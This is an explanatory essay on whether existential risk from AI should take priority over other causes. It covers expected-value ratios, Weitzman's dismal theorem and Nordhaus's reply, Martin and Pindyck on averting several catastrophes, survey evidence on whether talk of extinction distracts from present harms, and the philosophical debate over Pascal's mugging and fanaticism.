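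That is reassuring only if the other factors differ by much more. In the calculation above, with $1 billion already going to AI safety, the next dollar does more good there than in bednets if doubling that spending removes more than 0.03% of the risk. The calculation assumed 1%, so the result would reverse if that figure were 100 times too high. If the calculation also counted 10¹⁶ future people, AI safety's advantage would be over a million times larger, and no error within that range would reverse the result.

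### Side effects

The essayist Brian Tomasik challenges these enormous ratios in *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*, arguing that every project has side effects, including on the things other charities are trying to change. Saving children from malaria affects economic growth, politics and who becomes a scientist, and these in turn affect how well humanity handles dangerous technology. Greaves and MacAskill leave out such effects of bednets when they compare them with work on AI.

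Suppose that $1 million of AI safety research lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, and that $1 million of bednets lowers it by one in a billion through side effects. If only the far future matters, the AI research is 1,000 times as good. This ratio is the same whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴, because a larger future raises the value of both projects in the same proportion. An astronomical number of future people therefore doesn't give AI research an astronomical advantage unless the effect of bednets on extinction risk is almost exactly zero.

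A defender of AI safety work can reply that the side effects of bednets might well be harmful. Greaves and Tarsney point out that faster economic growth could bring forward dangerous AI before people are ready for it. If the good and bad side effects nearly cancel out in expectation, the ratio could be enormous, and if the bad ones are larger, bednets would do harm on balance. But nobody has a reliable way to show that the effects nearly cancel, so confidence in a ratio of a billion to one is hard to justify. A more modest ratio can still support budget dominance. In the earlier split between AI safety and global health, an advantage of 1,000 to 1 on the next dollar gave AI safety 87% of the money, while an advantage of 100 to 1 gave it less than half.

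## Several risks competing for money and attention

Even before AI, people wanted to put certain dangers ahead of everything else because so much was at stake. Economists have argued in much the same way about climate change, and other researchers about pandemics, nuclear war and even physics experiments. The parity objection is that if the reasoning works for one of these dangers, it works for all of them, and they can't all dominate policy.

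The physics case shows how easily this reasoning extends to other subjects. Around 2000, physicists considered whether a particle collider might create "killer strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. Some of them found it reassuring that the probability was at most 2 in 100,000. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls pointing out that this limit still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths, or very roughly 10¹³ if future people count. Kent now uses similar arithmetic to call for research into physics beyond quantum theory, which might make computers far more powerful and so change how AI develops. But Kent answers part of the parity objection by adding that, before acting on such a number, people have to look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is at least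 as high.

The existence of several comparably serious risks rules out some kinds of dominance but not others. Two risks that compete for the same money can't both have overriding priority, since any reduction in either would have to outweigh any reduction in the other. They also can't each take most of the budget. But one risk can still have marginal priority, because that priority can pass to another risk as spending changes.

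Parity also removes the astronomical numbers from any comparison between extinction risks. If AI and an engineered pandemic would each destroy the same future, the size of that future cancels out, as it did when AI research and bednets both affected the chance of extinction. Anyone who would put AI before pandemics has to show that a dollar spent on AI lowers the chance of extinction more than a dollar spent on pandemics. Extinction risks as a group may still matter more than anything else because of the size of the future.

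### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind in economics is about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases to estimate the risk of extreme warming if governments acted only gradually. He put the chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries at 5%, and the chance of more than 20°C at 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his argument depends on that imprecision.

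Weitzman's reasoning starts with fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data that contain few or no disasters. Allowing for the chance that the true curve is much wider than it looks makes extreme outcomes more probable. The distribution that combines all the possible curves has fat tails, even though each curve has thin ones.

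Whether the fat tail dominates the expected loss depends on how quickly harm grows compared with how quickly its probability falls. Suppose the value of consuming *c* is −1/*c*, so that each halving of consumption doubles the harm. If each further halving is one third as likely as the last, the added expected harm shrinks at each step and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Weitzman proved that, under quite general conditions, uncertainty about the width of the probability curve leads to the unlimited case. People would then give up an unlimited amount of present consumption to guarantee one more unit in the future, a result he called the dismal theorem.

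Nobody can pay an unlimited amount, so Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption, below which people die. The limit depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole and is measured in years of consumption. For a catastrophe with probability *q*, his equations make the largest share of consumption that society would give up

*w* = *qλ*/(1 + *qλ*).

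In Weitzman's own example, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and λ = 1,000, society would give up 83% of its consumption. It would give up 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly what studies of individual lives imply, and 98% if λ is 10,000. No one knows the right λ for a civilisation, so the finite figure the limit produces is nearly as hard to use as an infinite one.

This formula isn't specific to climate. Weitzman anticipated the parity objection and listed pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers to which the theorem might apply. He replied, correctly, that this was no reason to exempt climate change. But the theorem can't determine which danger should come first, because two unlimited losses can't be ranked. Weitzman instead ranked the dangers by probability, putting a large asteroid strike at about 10,000 times less likely than 20°C of warming.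 He also argued that natural selection had already tested something similar to most genetically modified crops. He gave no such argument about runaway computers, and said that his preference for prioritizing climate change might be "little more than raw intuition".

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that it described the world. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he separated cases in which unlikely disasters matter a lot from cases in which they matter without limit. The theorem describes only the second kind. Suppose a city must decide how far from a fault line people may build. Planning for a once-in-a-century earthquake might require a gap of 100 metres. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, the city can stop there. If the gap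 instead grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, with no end, there is no best policy.

Nordhaus showed that a fat tail isn't enough to make one catastrophic risk outweigh every other priority. The tail has to be very fat, or people very averse to loss, and the harm has to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. He found this last assumption unrealistic. It implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the odds of a hit were one in 10 to the power of a million. Societies tolerate tiny risks of complete ruin when removing them would cost too much.

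He also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting what anyone should do. The same would be true of any AI disaster that no policy could prevent.

Nordhaus concluded that the distribution of past collapses in consumption didn't have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. His historical evidence is weaker than his point about policy, because a record kept by survivors contains no collapse that ended civilisation. Anthoff and Tol (2021) later tested the theorem on three climate models. Two didn't support it, one did at low discount rates, and a meta-analysis couldn't rule it out. Even Weitzman never concluded that the world should spend 83% of its income on the climate. He thought his theorem favoured more caution about emissions, but he didn't know how much more.

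### Why averting one catastrophe changes the case for the next

Weitzman and Nordhaus considered one catastrophe at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this can give the wrong answer when there are several, because paying to avert one leaves less money for everything else.

Their simplest case has two periods, today and a later date. Consumption would be 1 in both, but two catastrophes will certainly strike at the later date, and each will halve whatever consumption is left. The value of consuming *c* is again −1/*c*. If society does nothing, it consumes 1 today and 1/4 at the later date, so its welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one catastrophe for free would raise welfare to −1 − 2 = −3, and averting both would raise it to −2.

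Society would therefore give up at most 40% of its consumption in both periods to avert one catastrophe, because −3/0.6 is −5. It would give up at most 60% to avert both, because −2/0.4 is also −5. The 40% limits for the two catastrophes taken separately add up to 80%, well above the 60% limit for averting both.

If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, an ordinary cost-benefit test approves both, because averting each is worth up to 40%. But averting one gives welfare of −3/0.65 = −4.62, and averting both gives −2/(0.65 × 0.65) = −4.73. Society should therefore avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which. Once it has paid for one, it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other, less than the 35% cost.

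Catastrophic risks compete for money, but until society starts paying to avert them, having many of them can also strengthen the case for dealing with each one. If there were just one catastrophe, society would pay at most 33% to avert it. If there were two, it would pay up to 40% to avert either one, because becoming poorer harms people more when they are already going to be poor.

### Why the worst danger may not come first

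Martin and Pindyck give an example in which it is a mistake to deal with the most serious catastrophe first and then see whether the others are still worth averting. Suppose the most serious danger is a war and the two lesser ones are a plague and a drought. Averting the war is worth up to half of consumption and costs a third. Averting each of the other two is worth up to three eighths and costs a fifth.

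To compare the options, they convert each benefit *w* and cost τ into units of welfare. With the same −1/*c* as before, *B* = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1 and *K* = 1/(1 − τ) − 1. Benefits then add up while costs multiply, and the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s).

The war has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and the others each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25.

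| What society averts | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Plague only | 1.28 |
| War only | 1.33 |
| War, plague and drought | 1.37 |
| War and plague | 1.39 |
| Plague and drought | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should avert the war. If it can avert more than one, the best plan is to avert the plague and the drought instead. Averting both costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the war, and does more good. Someone who starts with the war will miss this plan, because they will add the plague and stop there.

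This example treats every project as all or nothing, but nobody expects to eliminate the risk from AI outright. Martin and Pindyck also analyse partial reductions. If removing a danger in two halves costs the same as removing it all at once, the best policy in their model is to avert the plague and the drought completely and remove about 27% of the risk of war. War, the most serious danger, still gets some of the money, but it has the lowest priority.

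They also used rough figures for seven real dangers, none of them AI. The table gives costs and benefits as shares of consumption, for a society with moderate aversion to large losses (the −1/*c* used above) and for one with much stronger aversion.

| Danger | Cost | Worth at most, moderate aversion | Avert it? | Worth at most, strong aversion | Avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
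| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Averting any one of the seven catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet neither society should avert all of them. The more risk-averse society adds the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, and drops storms and bioterrorism. Martin and Pindyck call their figures speculative, so it would be a mistake to take the list as advice.

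These effects are large only when the projects are large. The $100 billion a year that Jones suggests for AI safety is too small a share of American GDP to change the case for funding anything else, but Jones's baseline of 15.8% is large enough to do so. If utility is −1/*c*, giving up that much consumption makes each remaining dollar about 41% more valuable, so every other project would have to do about 41% more good per dollar to be worth funding.

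### When the catastrophe kills people

In these examples, catastrophes make people poorer. Death, by contrast, "causes a total loss" for some of the population, while lower consumption is a smaller loss for everyone (*Averting Catastrophes that Kill*). In the 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck assume that a life is worth six times lifetime consumption. If so, people would pay as much to avoid a 1% chance of death as to avoid a drop in consumption of at least 5%.

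Martin and Pindyck (2019) developed this into a full model in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* and found that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. In their model, the risk of deaths and the risk of economic losses each make people willing to pay more to avoid the other. The risk of an economic collapse is therefore part of the reason people would pay so much to avoid a pandemic.

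The conversion from deaths to lost consumption can't extend to extinction, because at five to one, the death of a fifth of the population is already as bad as losing all consumption. Extinction also changes how dangers interact, because nobody survives one catastrophe to suffer the next. In an extinction version of the two-catastrophe case, each danger has an independent 50% chance of killing everyone, and averting each still costs 35%. Death counts as zero and a life at consumption *c* counts as 7 − 1/*c*, which makes a life worth six times lifetime consumption.

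| What society averts | Welfare if each catastrophe halves consumption | Welfare if each has a 50% chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 1.5 |
| One | −4.62 | 2.73 |
| Both | −4.73 | 4.63 |

Society should now avert both extinction risks. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other raises it from 50% to 100%. Success against one therefore makes work on the other more valuable. The opposite is true when catastrophes only make people poorer.

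This effect is much smaller at more typical risk estimates. With Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and assuming that either would kill everyone, removing the pandemic risk adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of survival if the AI risk remains and 3 points if it has been removed too. But the effect still favours working on several extinction risks together, so it doesn't support letting a single risk dominate.

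### Measures that serve several goals

Martin and Pindyck also account for policies that address more than one danger, by adding up the benefits and counting the cost once. In their table, the society with strong aversion to loss shouldn't pay 3% of consumption to stop bioterrorism. But if its measures against nuclear terrorism also stopped bioterrorists, it would get that protection at no extra cost.

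AI is linked in this way to most other dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that even existing AI systems may magnify other existential risks. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea of extinction by superintelligence, but warn that a flawed AI system in charge of nuclear weapons could have drastic consequences. They also expect AI to help generate clean power and limit climate change. AI could likewise raise or lower the risks in biology and computer security. A model that helps one person design a pathogen could help another design the vaccine, and either a power company or an attacker could use a model to find weaknesses in the company's software.

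These links make it hard to say how much each risk should get. Suppose that one of Ord's three percentage points for engineered pandemics comes from pathogens that people design with AI. Counting that point as AI risk instead would raise the AI figure from 10% to 11% and lower the pandemic figure from 3% to 2%. AI would then look five and a half times as dangerous as pandemics instead of about three times, although the actual danger would be the same. Funders can avoid this problem by comparing projects by their effect on total risk. For example, vaccines that factories can produce quickly protect people from a new virus whether or not its maker used AI.

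Measures against one danger can also make another worse. Weitzman asked how the worst risks of climate change compare with those of the proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Similarly, slowing AI development to make it safer may delay better defences against pandemics. Counting only the risk from AI will make slowing down look better than it is, and counting only the risk from disease will make it look worse.

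### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Dangers compete for attention as well as money. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and the public can't think about everything at once. They fear that making extinction by AI a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, AI's effect on workers, climate change and nuclear war. They compare it with an asteroid strike, which people know could happen but spend little to prevent. They think research on it should continue, but that it shouldn't rank with pandemics and nuclear war.

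They also argue that rules aimed at superintelligence may be poorly suited to present problems. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This argument is stronger than the general one about limited attention because it identifies a policy that might help with one problem and make another worse.

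Whether shifting attention to extinction is a distraction depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues call it "an extremely unlikely scenario", so for them the shift is almost entirely a loss. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate would see the shift as overdue. The claim that talk of extinction distracts people already assumes the risk is small, so it can't be a separate reason to believe that it is.

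AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that longtermist ideas get outsized resources because they suit technology companies, which can fund safety research while avoiding responsibility for immediate harms. It points to a fellowship programme, run by the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the grantmaker had access to lawmakers, but not that Heinrich or anyone else did less about discrimination or jobs as a result.

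Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could support each other. They think this becomes impossible once people treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now. That is a good objection to giving AI risk overriding priority, but a much weaker objection to giving it marginal priority, which still allows people to compare AI safety with other causes.

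*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step of the distraction argument and finds its causal claims doubtful, including the claim that talk of extinction brings more hype and investment to AI. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

### The survey experiments

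The best evidence on the question comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

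As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | *P*, adjusted for multiple tests |
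|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few odd results are likely by chance. Participants in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

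The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the study measured people's responses to a few headlines, which can't show what years of news coverage might do. More importantly, people can raise their rating of one danger without lowering their rating of another, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry, or a foundation with money for one more grant, has to choose. Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

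Evidence about institutions is much thinner. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords found fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. At least some legislators, then, had heard about extinction risk and still wanted to put immediate harms first, though their warning suggests they thought other policymakers might not. Public pressure may not lead lawmakers to prioritise extinction risk either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

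*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still describes the distraction claim as contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to track hearings, laws and grants over time and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

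Coefficient Giving greatly increased its commitments to both AI safety and global health in 2026, which is a small piece of evidence that money for one cause needn't come from another. But malaria programmes don't need the same experts or regulators as AI safety. Any crowding out would be most likely to appear in work on biased algorithms, which often needs the same people AI safety does.

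## Very small probabilities of very large stakes

The physicists who took comfort in a 2-in-100,000 limit on the chance of a collider disaster were relying on a common instinct that people can ignore a small enough chance, whatever is at stake. This instinct conflicts with expected-value reasoning, in which any probability above zero matters if the possible loss is large enough. Critics of the case for AI risk sometimes object that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number can justify anything, and they often call such reasoning Pascal's mugging.

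### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the original case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for writing very large numbers, and even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the listener gives the threat any ordinary tiny probability, such as one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths is still unimaginably large.

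*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the case into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun makes Pascal an offer for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

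The real Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, and since all the rewards are infinite, they seem to cancel out. That reply doesn't work against the mugger, whose powers are "strictly finite". Finite stakes cancel only if their probabilities balance exactly, and there is no reason to expect that.

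Pascal's best defence comes early in the dialogue, when the mugger raises his offer from 100 livres to 20,000 and Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability that the mugger will pay. If that probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. Yudkowsky worries that it may not, because one common approach gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, and a number like 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe.

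Some arguments about existential risk use even smaller probabilities. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that a future civilisation could support 10⁵² digital lives. Bostrom gave this figure a 1% chance of being correct and concluded that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (1 in 10²⁰) would be worth far more than a billion lives. That reduction is 10,000 times smaller than the probability Pascal gives the mugger. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses similar reasoning about humanity's future to ask for a free pint.

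### Fanaticism and the deathbed tickets

Philosophers call this view **fanaticism**. It holds that for any good *g*, however great, and any probability *p* above zero, however small, some finite prize *G* is large enough that a chance *p* of *G* is better than *g* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is committed to this, since *G* only has to be worth more than *g*/*p*. If *g* is saving a billion lives and *p* is one in a trillion, *G* has to be worth more than saving 10²¹ lives.

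*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism follows from assumptions much weaker than expected value maximization, so rejecting that rule is not enough to avoid it. In the paper's example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. If you accept, he offers another swap, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

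| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 4,603 | 1 followed by 4,603 zeros | 1% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a bargain, but if you accept all 50,000 you will almost certainly die that night.

The exact numbers don't matter. If a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, then from any sure good we can construct a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed but better than the one before, until the probability is as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last gamble is better than the sure good. This conclusion is known as fanaticism, though Beckstead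 and Thomas call it recklessness.

Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism must therefore deny one of the two assumptions. One option is to deny that a bigger prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The other is to give up transitivity. But someone who prefers every ticket to the one before, and the original ticket to the last, would pay a little for each swap and then pay again to get the original back. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it is fair to take the idea more seriously given how bad the other options are.

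Timidity can require rejecting a clear improvement, although it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer then offers 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault, and keeps going. Each change multiplies the number saved without a fault by ten and lowers the number saved with a fault by one. After a thousand changes, the machine saves a vast number of people with probability 9.9% and otherwise nobody. A timid person who thinks that saving any number of people with probability 9.9% is no better than saving 1,000 with probability 10% has to reject at least one of these changes.

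### Ways to avoid fanaticism, and what they cost

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. If no number of extra years could be worth more than 1,000 times one year, the sure year is better than any ticket with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, which includes every ticket after about 6,900 swaps. Some people find such a limit plausible for a single life. A limit on the value of helping more people is harder to believe, since the billionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first.

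A limit on total value also makes the importance of helping people depend on events far away. If enough wonderful lives have been lived in distant galaxies, total value is close to the limit and ending poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this absurd. They add that a limit can still favor long shots. Historians in a utopia might be unable to rule out completely a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. It may then be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy is real than to help everyone only if it isn't, even though it almost certainly isn't. The reason is that if the past was as good as it seems, total value is already so near the limit that nothing anyone does now makes much difference to it.

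Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton's main argument, according to Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, is that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of decisions, but nobody lives long enough to have much chance of winning a one-in-a-trillion gamble. Wilkinson replies that in ethics it matters how the whole world goes, and the world contains enough decisions for such gambles to succeed eventually. This reply is weaker for extinction than for most other causes, because gambles average out only if they are largely independent, and everyone working to prevent human extinction is betting on the same event.

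The simplest version of the rule fails because any outcome can be divided into less likely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version, **tail discounting**. Except to break ties, it ignores the very best and very worst outcomes a choice might have, up to some total probability such as 1 in 100,000. The results still depend heavily on the exact threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that fell just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one good life that fell just above it.

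People who ignore small probabilities may also pay money and get nothing in return. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers several such "money pumps" and finds one of them especially hard to answer. It relies on the fact that a probability can rise above the threshold as events unfold. Suppose someone ignores chances below 1 in a million. They hold a ticket that gives a 1 in 500,000 chance of a fabulous prize, but only if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Before the roll, their chance of winning is 1 in 5 million, so they treat the ticket as worthless and pay a cent to exchange it for one that gives $10 if the die lands on 1. If it does land on 1, the chance of the fabulous prize is now above the threshold, and they pay another cent to switch back. They end up with their original ticket and two cents less. They could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but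 then they would sometimes have to turn down an offer they prefer at the time.

A third possibility is that people should be averse to risk. In the best-developed theory of risk aversion, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. This weighting doesn't rule out fanaticism unless value also has a limit. If a person squares the probability of winning, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, and they would still choose the gamble over a sure thing if the prize were more than a trillion times as good.

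Risk aversion can strengthen the case for preventing extinction, because extinction is one of the worse outcomes. Suppose a project would raise humanity's chance of surviving from 90% to 90.1%. If a risk-averse person weights survival by the square of its probability, the weight rises from 0.81 to about 0.8118, which is 1.8 times the increase in the probability itself. A person who is cautious about how the world turns out should therefore care more about reducing the risk than an expected-value maximiser would. Someone who is cautious about wasting their own money might instead prefer a project that is sure to help.

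### Should people accept fanaticism?

Wilkinson argues that people should accept fanaticism, mainly because rejecting it has even stranger consequences. He also points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

One of these arguments concerns someone who would rather save one life for certain than have a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, and who is very unsure how well life went for the ancient Egyptians. For any target for the total value of the world's history, saving one life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by less than one life. The gamble, if it pays off, can make up a huge shortfall. If the person's uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, a shortfall of less than one life is less than a billionth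 as likely as a shortfall of any size. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching the target, and with the right kind of uncertainty this is true for every target.

One option must be better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every target and a better chance of reaching some. Even most critics of expected value accept this principle, which is called **stochastic dominance**. It implies that the person should take the gamble after all, simply because they are unsure about events that their choice can't affect. Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, and that the person could settle it with years of research. They know they would go back to preferring the sure life whatever they discovered, yet they have to prefer the gamble until they do the research.

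Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, isn't persuaded by such arguments, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. One of these principles is separability, the idea that if one gamble is better than another, it is still better when you add the same distant events to both. Russell imagines a lottery *W* that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each outcome, so *W* is better than either. Separability then implies that two copies of *W*, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than *X* here and *Y* there.

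But the results of *X* and *Y* can depend on an extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many as *W*. If it lands tails, the results are swapped. This gives *X* and *Y* the probabilities described above, but together they always create twice as many lives as *W*, just as two copies of *W* would. So the pair that was supposed to be worse is equally good. Russell concludes that separability can't be true without exceptions, at least if only the number of happy lives matters. Narrower versions of the principle can still support fanaticism, and he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

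Fanatics have other problems. They prefer some gambles to every one of the possible results, so whatever they win, they would rather trade it for another chance to play. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have also written about fanaticism's unwelcome theoretical consequences. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics who allow for infinite value should prefer any chance of it to any finite good. If our descendants were such fanatics, they could build a utopia but would keep spending nearly everything on research into the infinite, even if they were nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the more plausible ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid some of the standard objections, and that fanatics face the rest too.

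Tarsney looks for a position between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality requires people to limit how much weight they give to tiny probabilities. He shows that a general form of anti-fanaticism contradicts three principles that are hard to give up: preferences shouldn't be circular, an option that is clearly better in every respect should be preferred, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism shouldn't replace it with the opposite requirement. They can accept that some choices between a sure good and a remote chance of a vast one have no uniquely rational answer.

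This seems the most reasonable position at present. It means that a case for AI risk is weak if it works only when fanaticism is true, but also that pointing out a small probability isn't enough to refute the case.

### Three probabilities

People who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging often don't say which probability they think is tiny. They could mean at least three: the probability that a catastrophe happens, the probability that a society's policy changes whether it happens, or the probability that one person's contribution does. The next table gives rough figures for each, using estimates from earlier sections. The last row assumes that a donation's effect is proportional to its size.

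| What would happen | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 1 in 10 |
| A $400 billion national package prevents a global catastrophe within a decade (Shulman and Thornley) | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion of AI safety spending prevents an existential catastrophe (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $1,000 donation to AI safety prevents one | 1 in 100 billion |

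The 1 in 10 estimate may or may not be sound, but anyone who believes it is not dealing with a tiny probability. The same is true of a government that believes it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the outcome. Only the donor's chance is small enough to resemble the mugger's, and even that is 100,000 times higher than the probability Pascal gives.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes how Greaves and MacAskill have compared acting on such chances to taking ordinary safety precautions. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. The post finds the comparison unconvincing, and there is good reason to be wary of it, because the habit of wearing a seat belt protects against a much larger risk than that of a single 500-mile drive. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years runs a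 total risk of about 1 in 1,000, while a donor who gives $1,000 every year for 50 years still has only a 1 in 2 billion chance of making the difference.

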